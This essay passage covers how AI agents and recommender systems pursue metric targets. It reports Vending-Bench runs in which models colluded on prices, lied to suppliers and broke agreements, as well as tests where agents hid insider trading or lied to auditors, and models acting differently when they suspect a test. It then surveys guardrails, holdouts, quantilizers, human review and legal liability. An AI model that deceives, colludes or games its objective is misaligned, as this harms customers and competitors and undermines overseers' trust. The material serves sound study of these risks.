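Models that behaved worse did not consistently make more money. GPT-5.5 refused to join any cartel and finished ahead of Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol broke far fewer truces than Opus 5 but earned more, about $7,400 against $7,000. Opus 4.8, however, behaved better than its predecessors and made less money. Because there were so few runs and the models differ in many ways, these results do not show whether honesty reduces a shopkeeper's profit.

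Andon Labs argues that models misbehave if their training environment rewarded it. The test can't confirm this, because it was run on finished models and their training is private. It shows only which methods a model uses when its instructions specify an amount of money and nothing else. Nobody told Fable 5 to make a competitor dependent on it, so that plan came from the model. It is harder to tell how much its wider willingness to lie and collude came from the instruction to do "whatever it takes".

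### Knowing the rule and breaking it

The vending-machine agents often recognised that they were breaking a rule. In one run Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, and then suggested to its rivals that they divide up products or set minimum prices.

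Other tests have found the same pattern with different rules. Two of the 2024 tests cited in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* put models in business roles. In one, a trading agent built on GPT-4 concealed insider trading while under pressure to perform. In the other, a simulated company assistant lied to users and auditors. GPT-4 is an old model, but several 2026 models also broke the rule in KnownLieBench's refund cases, which similarly set a performance record against a written rule.

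Andon Labs noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. The company speculates that what the model refuses to do depends more on how easily someone could detect the act than on how much harm it does. Another possibility is that safety training included more examples of blatant fraud than of quiet collusion. A single evaluation can't distinguish the two explanations.

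These results are harder to interpret when a model knows it is in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that believes nobody can be hurt may treat lying to a supplier like bluffing at poker, which most people would not count as dishonest. Human negotiators also commonly claim to have a better offer. Refusing refunds and breaking agreements are harder to excuse as play. A model that suspects an ethics test may also behave better than it would in a real job.

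A company can't assume that a released model will tell a test from real work, or that it will be honest whenever it thinks the work is real. In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the academic Dr Shevlin suggests that models usually go through final stages of training before release that make them much harder to push into such scheming. Andon Labs has since found similar conduct in Fable 5 and Opus 5, which weakens that reassurance. TechFeed points out that, only days before the Opus 5 results, Anthropic had announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a general audit samples many situations, while Vending-Bench applies one strong incentive for a simulated year.

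### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instructions, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was "to generate profits" by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published part did not tell the model to do whatever it took.

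The agent, nicknamed Claudius, gave away too much to make a profit. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who made up almost all of its customers. After someone pointed this out, it agreed to stop, but it resumed discounts within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

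Claudius also made false statements. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it once claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. These were errors, since they did nothing to increase profit. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests, even though its instructions told it to make a profit.

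Project Vend used milder instructions than Vending-Bench, but comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the wording, because Project Vend also used an older model and its customers were real people who enjoyed trying to trick it. No published test has put the same model in the same shop with and without the order to do "whatever it takes".

In a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash with a tool for setting business targets. Anthropic says it did this to give Claudius "more pressure to perform". It also moved the project to the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, improved the tools and opened shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business then became profitable, with few weeks of negative margins. Because these changes came together, it is unclear how much the pressure contributed.

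Andon Labs runs similar machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Customers can request items and place custom orders over Slack, a workplace messaging service, so a false promise would reach a real buyer. These customers are unusual, though, because people who work with AI are more likely than most shoppers to test what the agent says.

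## Foreseeing the strategies, limiting them and answering for them

A company that gives software a target can try to foresee how the software might reach it. Many of the strategies that surprised companies look simple afterwards, and a few hours' thought could have revealed some of them before they affected any customers. Companies can't foresee every strategy, so they also limit what the software may do, though each limit has drawbacks.

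### Listing the routes to a higher number

One way to predict strategies takes three steps:

1. List every way the metric could rise, including ways that nobody at the company would approve.
2. Estimate how easy each route is (how far the number would move, how soon and at what cost) and how much harm it would do to customers and to the business objective.
3. Ask which routes the system can reach with the actions it has, and which ones A/B tests might select even if the system's own training would not.

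The routes to block before launch are the ones that are easy, harmful and within reach. It helps to write the metric as a formula first, because each part of the formula is something that could change. For a game studio that wants its players to stay for years, the formula is:

day-30 retention = recruits who log in on day 30 / all recruits

| Route to higher day-30 retention | Ease | Harm | What can reach it |
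|---|---|---|---|
| Make the game better | Hard and slow | None | Designers |
| Give away a valuable item on day 30 | Easy | The figure stops measuring loyalty | Rewards system |
| Warn players that they are about to lose a streak or an item | Easy | Pressure, and play that people regret | Notification system |
| Stop advertising where recruits rarely stay | Easy | Fewer players in total | Advertising system |
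| Arrange wins for players who are likely to quit | Moderate | Other players have to lose | Matchmaker |
| Sell something early, so that leaving feels like a waste | Moderate | Worst for people who cannot afford it | Offer system |
| Count a background connection as a login | Very easy | The figure means nothing | Anyone who edits the logging |

Some of these strategies take little work. Suppose that 70 of 10,000 new players log in on day 30, and that 4,000 of the new players came from an advertising network that supplied only 10 of the 70. If the studio drops the network, retention rises from 0.7% to 1%, although the studio has ten fewer loyal players. If a gift instead brings back one in 100 of the 9,930 who would have stayed away, retention rises to 1.7%. Raising retention as much by improving the game might take a year.

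Harm is harder to estimate than ease, because company data often omit it. In *Data-Driven Game Development* (2020), Seif El-Nasr and Kleinman discuss earlier work showing that algorithms built to raise spending and prevent churn do not factor in whether a player can afford to spend. They also point to reports of players who neglect school, work or family, though they note the view that there is little evidence of clinical addiction to games. A churn model would score a player who neglects these things as a success. Someone has to ask players, or people who know them, what the extra play replaced.

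The third step needs repeating whenever the system is given a new action. A matchmaking system cannot send notifications, but a sales agent with access to email can make promises, threaten and negotiate. A studio that tests every part of its game against day-30 retention can end up with every strategy in the table, because the tests keep whichever version scores higher.

### What a list would have caught, and what it would have missed

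Several known strategies would have been near the top of such a list. Anyone asked how a recommender could get more clicks might have mentioned provocative titles, which were a problem on YouTube before they were one on LessWrong. Flattery is an obvious way to get a thumbs-up, and starting an argument is an obvious way to get comments. At Bing, a list of ways to raise queries per user would have included "make people search again", which is what the bug did. But a correct prediction does not prevent harm if the company is willing to accept it. A Facebook employee had warned about controversial posts before the company found the harm in its data.

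A list of possible strategies is weaker against those that work only on some people. The model that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful wishes only in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. A team might cross this strategy off its list, because using it on every user would lower a chatbot's average rating. The remedy is to check whether each strategy would work on any group that the system can recognise.

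A list would not have helped much with the robot that walked on its elbows either, since the team believed it was impossible to walk without using feet. The list would probably also have left out the possibility that a line warning GPT-4 not to undermine profitability would raise its prices.

In other cases, a metric rises because of something that seemed unlikely to raise it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign to get users of a short-video platform to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

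Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned from the campaign. It had shown some users so little celebrity content that it had no data showing they liked it. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content. Random assignment provides solid evidence that the campaign caused the rise, while the explanation rests on patterns in the platform's logs that are consistent with it. A team listing ways to increase late-night use would probably not have included a campaign against it.

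### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen by more than a set margin, however much it improves the target. GitLab's *Experimentation Best Practices* describes a social media company that applies one to notifications. For each 1% gain in use from extra notifications, the company allows only a fixed rise in the rate at which people switch notifications off. This guardrail addresses one of the listed strategies.

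Spotify turned the idea into a formal rule, which Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out. In their example, a team wants people to play more music. The company releases the change only if four conditions hold:

- Minutes of music clearly rise (the success metric).
- Minutes of podcasts do not fall by more than the margin (the guardrail).
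- Nothing the company monitors clearly gets worse, including the share of users whose app crashes.
- The test itself was sound, for example because the two groups had the intended sizes.

Because a change has to pass every guardrail, adding more raises the risk of rejecting a good change but not of approving a bad one. If a harmless change has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. To compensate, the company needs larger tests. With one success metric and four guardrails, a company that wants an 80% chance of approving a good change can allow each test a 4% risk of wrongly rejecting it, instead of 20%. By the standard formula for a one-sided test at the 5% level, that takes nearly twice as many users.

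Companies report that guardrails stop many releases. On the blog for its testing product, Spotify reports a rollback rate of 42%, which it attributes to automatic, compulsory guardrails. It advises teams to set the guardrails before a test begins, because people who have already seen the results will explain away any decline. The rollback rate shows that guardrails change decisions, but not how many of the rejected changes would have hurt users.

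### Why another metric gives the optimiser something else to game

A guardrail is also a proxy, so a system can satisfy it without serving its purpose. If the rate at which people switch off notifications must stay low, a version that hides the switch will pass. Annoyed users may then silence the app in their phone's settings, which the guardrail does not measure, or delete it.

Suppose that 45 of 100 candidate versions raise retention. Ten do so by improving the game, 30 through an annoyance that the guardrail measures, and five through an annoyance that it does not measure. The guardrail removes the 30, which cuts the harmful share of the apparent successes from 35 in 45 (78%) to five in 15 (33%). But the company's figures do not show the harm in those five versions, and if they raise retention more than the real improvements do, the company will release one of them.

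Small losses that a guardrail permits can also add up. If it allows each change to reduce podcast listening by up to 1%, 20 successive releases that each reach that limit would reduce listening by 18%, though no single test would show a breach. Comparing the current product with a version that lacks all the recent changes would reveal the total loss.

How hard the company optimises against the guardrail also matters. If it adds the guardrail to the training reward, the system can learn to satisfy the guardrail without serving its purpose. If it uses the guardrail only to approve releases, it tests far fewer candidates against it, so the guardrail should remain informative for longer.

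### Long-run holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who don't receive a change for months or years while everyone else does. Some holdouts receive none of the recent changes. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes such a group at Facebook, which runs thousands of tests a day and uses the group to measure the tests' combined effect over time.

Google used long experiments to study advertising. Suppose a results page shows two advertisements and people click on each one 3% of the time, which gives six clicks per 100 pages. Adding a third advertisement might lower the rate to 2.7% but raise the total to 8.1 clicks. If people then learn to ignore advertisements and the rate drifts down to 1.9%, the total falls to 5.7, below the original six. Someone relying on a two-week test would still add the third advertisement, because the test would end before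 the rate had fallen that far.

What people have learned is hard to separate from the immediate effect of seeing more advertisements. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain two methods that Google used. In the first, the experimental and control groups see identical pages after the experiment ends, so any remaining difference in clicking comes from their earlier experience. In the second, Google shows the changed page to a new random group each day, for that day only, and compares it with a group that has seen the changed page all along. Both groups see the same page that day, so any difference in clicking comes from what the group with longer exposure has learned.

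The studies found that people's willingness to click rose or fell with the quality of the advertisements they had been shown. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. This is Google's account of its own success, but it describes removing advertisements that short tests could have favoured.

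Sigerson and colleagues collected other cases in which the early result pointed the wrong way.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a test group | After one month, the group saw about 0.4% more items | After two years, the group was less active |
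| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the holdout |

All three concern the quality of what people see, an area where specialists expect early results to reverse. The changes that looked costly at first were better for users and, in the end, for the company.

Long tests do not always favour the gentler option. Several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and came back less often throughout. A longer test still uses the same metric, and retention will be higher whether a ranked feed keeps people because they value it or because they have formed a habit they dislike.

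The main drawback is time. Google's studies usually took about three months each and produced one observation apiece, so the company had very little data to learn from. Users in a holdout also go without improvements, and engineers have to maintain an old version of the product. Companies tend to end tests early when the results are dramatic, so the tests that run long may not be typical.

### Hard rules over a model's output

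Some companies put fixed rules between a model and its users. An article on HackerNoon, a technology site, proposes that software that adjusts a game's difficulty should not let a player's win rate vary by more than 10% over seven days. If the model's choice would break this rule, the software discards the choice and uses a fallback. The rule would keep the game from suddenly becoming easy for a player who had been losing all week, a change that the article argues would feel like cheating.

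Such rules are quick to change because they are separate from the model. Removing unwanted behaviour from the training data instead can alter the model's other predictions in ways that are harder to detect. If the company records every discarded choice, it can also see which forbidden outputs the model scores highly and in what circumstances, so the team can notice early a strategy it may not have listed.

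The drawback is that rules multiply. The article warns that the layer can grow until it, rather than the model, makes most of the product decisions. It reports no test results and came from a company that was building software for adaptive games.

Prices suit this approach because a rule can state the limit exactly. Runge (2025), in *Experimentation in Gaming*, recommends setting prices by country within a fixed range, for example with the highest price at most twice the lowest, and then tailoring offers to individual players. He presents this as a safe compromise between marketers who want personal prices and game teams worried about fairness. The offers he describes carry a discount or bonus, so a pricing model could not use them to charge a desperate player ten times the usual price, whatever it had learned about that player.

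Rules work less well on behaviour that people cannot define precisely. A studio can cap a price, but a rule that separates flattery from encouragement is much harder to write. Blocking one strategy also leaves the others available. When the booking chatbot could no longer lie, it began to discourage people from travelling. LessWrong's quotas for older posts worked better because they changed which posts the recommender could promote.

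### Choosing among good options instead of the best

All of these limits assume that the company can name the harm. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a method that also works when the company cannot (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top 10%, for example.

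Suppose a game studio has 1,000 messages that its staff have sent to players who stopped playing. One falsely says that the studio will delete the player's account. It wins back more players than any other message, but the lie would eventually cost the studio $50,000 in refunds and lost trust, which the score does not include. The table compares four ways of choosing a message.

| How the software picks a message | Players won back per 100 | Chance of the false threat | Expected hidden cost |
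|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.1% | $50 |
| At random from the best 100 | 4.1 | 1% | $500 |
| At random from the best 10 | 6.3 | 10% | $5,000 |
| The single best | 9.0 | 100% | $50,000 |

Picking from the top 10% makes any message at most ten times as likely as before. The expected hidden cost can therefore rise at most tenfold, even if nobody foresaw the harm. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundredfold. Taylor proved the general result for costs that can only make an action worse than its score suggests.

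The guarantee depends on the ordinary actions being fairly safe. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were false threats and threats scored best, all of the top 100 would be threats. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. One choice from the top 10% makes an action up to ten times as likely, but two in a row can make a particular pair of actions up to 100 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer also can't invent new actions, because it picks only from those in the starting distribution.

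Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a program meant to walk earned reward for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell. In another, a pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. Carey trained quantilizers on the better human demonstrations and compared them with programs that maximised the flawed reward and programs that copied all the demonstrations.

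The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain copying only in the walking task, and only with the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than copying, so the abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains that copying should win when the score hardly distinguishes one ordinary action from another, because choosing the higher-scoring ones then adds risk and gains little.

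Later work applies a related idea to systems that generate several outputs and keep the highest-scoring one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality must rise and then fall as selection gets stronger, and proposes an algorithm for finding how strongly to select. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies systems that control robots. The researchers generated 75 candidate actions and, instead of always taking the top one, drew one at random with better odds for higher scores. They tried four selection strengths on 60 test cases. No strength was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error, and the researchers call the benefit modest.

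The obstacle for a business is that this method requires deliberately passing over the version with the best measured result. In the example, the studio would win back about four players per 100 instead of nine, to avoid a harm that nobody has yet observed.

### A human veto

A person reviewing a system's behaviour can object to problems that no metric records. Airbnb combines human review with guardrails. InfoQ (2021) reported that Airbnb's system flags about 25 experiments a month for review and that the company stops about five of them. The other 20 or so go ahead, either because the alarm was false or because the reviewers accepted the trade-off, but these figures don't show how many fall into each group.

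A reviewer can veto only the behaviour they see, and rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a chatbot manipulates one user in 50, a reviewer who can recognise the manipulation has a 33% chance of finding a case in 20 random conversations and an 87% chance in 100. Reading the conversations of the users with the most to lose would reveal manipulation sooner than reading at random.

The specialists gathered by Sigerson and colleagues thought it appropriate for decision-makers to adjust a forecast using what they know about a change, for example from user interviews. They distrusted elaborate forecasts that nobody could explain, because people need to know why a number moved. A reviewer who knows only that retention rose cannot veto the strategy that raised it, because they don't know what it was.

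Relying on judgement also has drawbacks. Reviews slow releases, and people are bad at guessing what users will like. Managers may also overrule reviewers whose doubts get in the way of a good result, as OpenAI did when its testers were uneasy about the flattering model.

### "Nobody specified it and nobody foresaw it"

When a discovered strategy harms people, a company might defend itself like this:

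1. Nobody specified the behaviour.
2. Nobody foresaw it.
3. People are to blame only for what they specified or foresaw.
4. Therefore nobody is to blame.

The first premise may be true, but it leaves out the choices that led to the behaviour. Somebody chose the metric, the data, the available actions and how hard to search. The easy wins in the matchmaking example came from the choice to minimise predicted churn. A company accused of choosing an imperfect proxy can fairly reply that every objective is imperfect and that it had to choose one. That reply does not excuse a company that never compared the alternatives, or one that told an agent to do whatever it takes.

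As for the second premise, a company may know the general danger without foreseeing the details, just as a builder who leaves a hole uncovered does not know who will fall in. Economists have known since the 1970s that measures become less reliable when they are used as targets, and anyone who builds a recommender can read about clickbait. Still, "something may go wrong" is too vague to act on, so whether the company deserves blame depends on how hard it would have been to find out more. It would have taken OpenAI little effort, since it had no release test for sycophancy although Anthropic had built one in 2022. The platform that sent sleep reminders has a much better excuse, though people judging in hindsight will tend to think that even its result was obvious.

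The third premise is false as an account of how people assign blame. A driver who hits a cyclist without having looked in the mirror is at fault for not seeing the cyclist. If blame required knowledge, companies would also gain by not checking their systems, and a team that audited its own chatbot would be worse off than one that did not.

The defence no longer holds once people understand the strategy and could remove it but keep it. They have then adopted it, and it no longer matters for blame that an algorithm found it first. Facebook's leadership knew what its downstream component promoted and left the component in place for most posts. A manager who saw only a rising graph has not adopted the strategy, but may be at fault for not asking why the graph was rising.

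Blame is also separate from the duty to repair harm. The studio in the matchmaking example could owe players refunds even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, because it kept the revenue.

### The social media addiction trials

Courts and regulators took up these questions in 2026. Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement between firms, but a firm can be negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, even if nobody intended the harm.

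On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley. She had accused the companies of intentionally addicting her as a child and causing anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. According to *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026), the jury found that the companies designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn of the risks. Kaley had also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

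The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, after finding malice, oppression or fraud, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) describes some of the evidence, including an internal Meta document on return visits. It showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to come back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram required users to be at least 13. (The headline says "guilty", but this was a civil case.)

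Both companies rejected the verdict. Meta said that teenagers' mental health "is profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). Google said the case misunderstood YouTube, which it called a responsibly built streaming platform and not a social media site. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

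The verdict rests largely on features that people designed. Kaley's lawyers pointed to endless scrolling, videos that play automatically and beauty filters. They also blamed recommendation algorithms, but the reported findings do not separate what the companies built from what their software learned. The case therefore does not settle how a court would treat a harmful strategy that software learned without anyone designing it. Under the jury's reasoning, though, a company that knew of the danger and gave no warning would find it hard to defend itself by arguing that nobody had designed the strategy.

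More than 1,500 similar cases were pending when the trial ended. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection laws and failed to protect children from sexual predators. The jury set damages at $375 million.

### European action on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. This comes close to a legal duty to list the harmful strategies a system might find. A company that never looked for such strategies cannot easily defend itself by saying it did not foresee one, because failing to look can itself break the law.

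In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had broken the act. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission blamed features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay for putting users into "autopilot mode", and judged that TikTok's risk assessment had not adequately addressed them. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. It could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide annual revenue.

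The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the act makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. On that view, a strategy's origin matters much less than its result. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, similarly argues that addictive design belongs to the service as a whole, because features, personal data and algorithms combine to maximise engagement. That definition would include behaviour that no designer planned, but it may also make it harder for a company to know in advance what it has to change.

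The Commission opened proceedings against the shopping site Shein in the same month, partly over points and other rewards for activity. In July it reached preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, reports that Meta would have to disable autoplay and infinite scrolling or face a fine of up to $12 billion, about 6% of its 2025 revenue. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its For You recommendation feed, which it said risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

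One change the Commission had suggested to TikTok in February was effective screen breaks, including at night. The sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied had the same purpose but raised late-night use. A regulator that orders breaks would therefore need to measure use for some weeks afterwards, because the recommender takes time to learn from how people respond.
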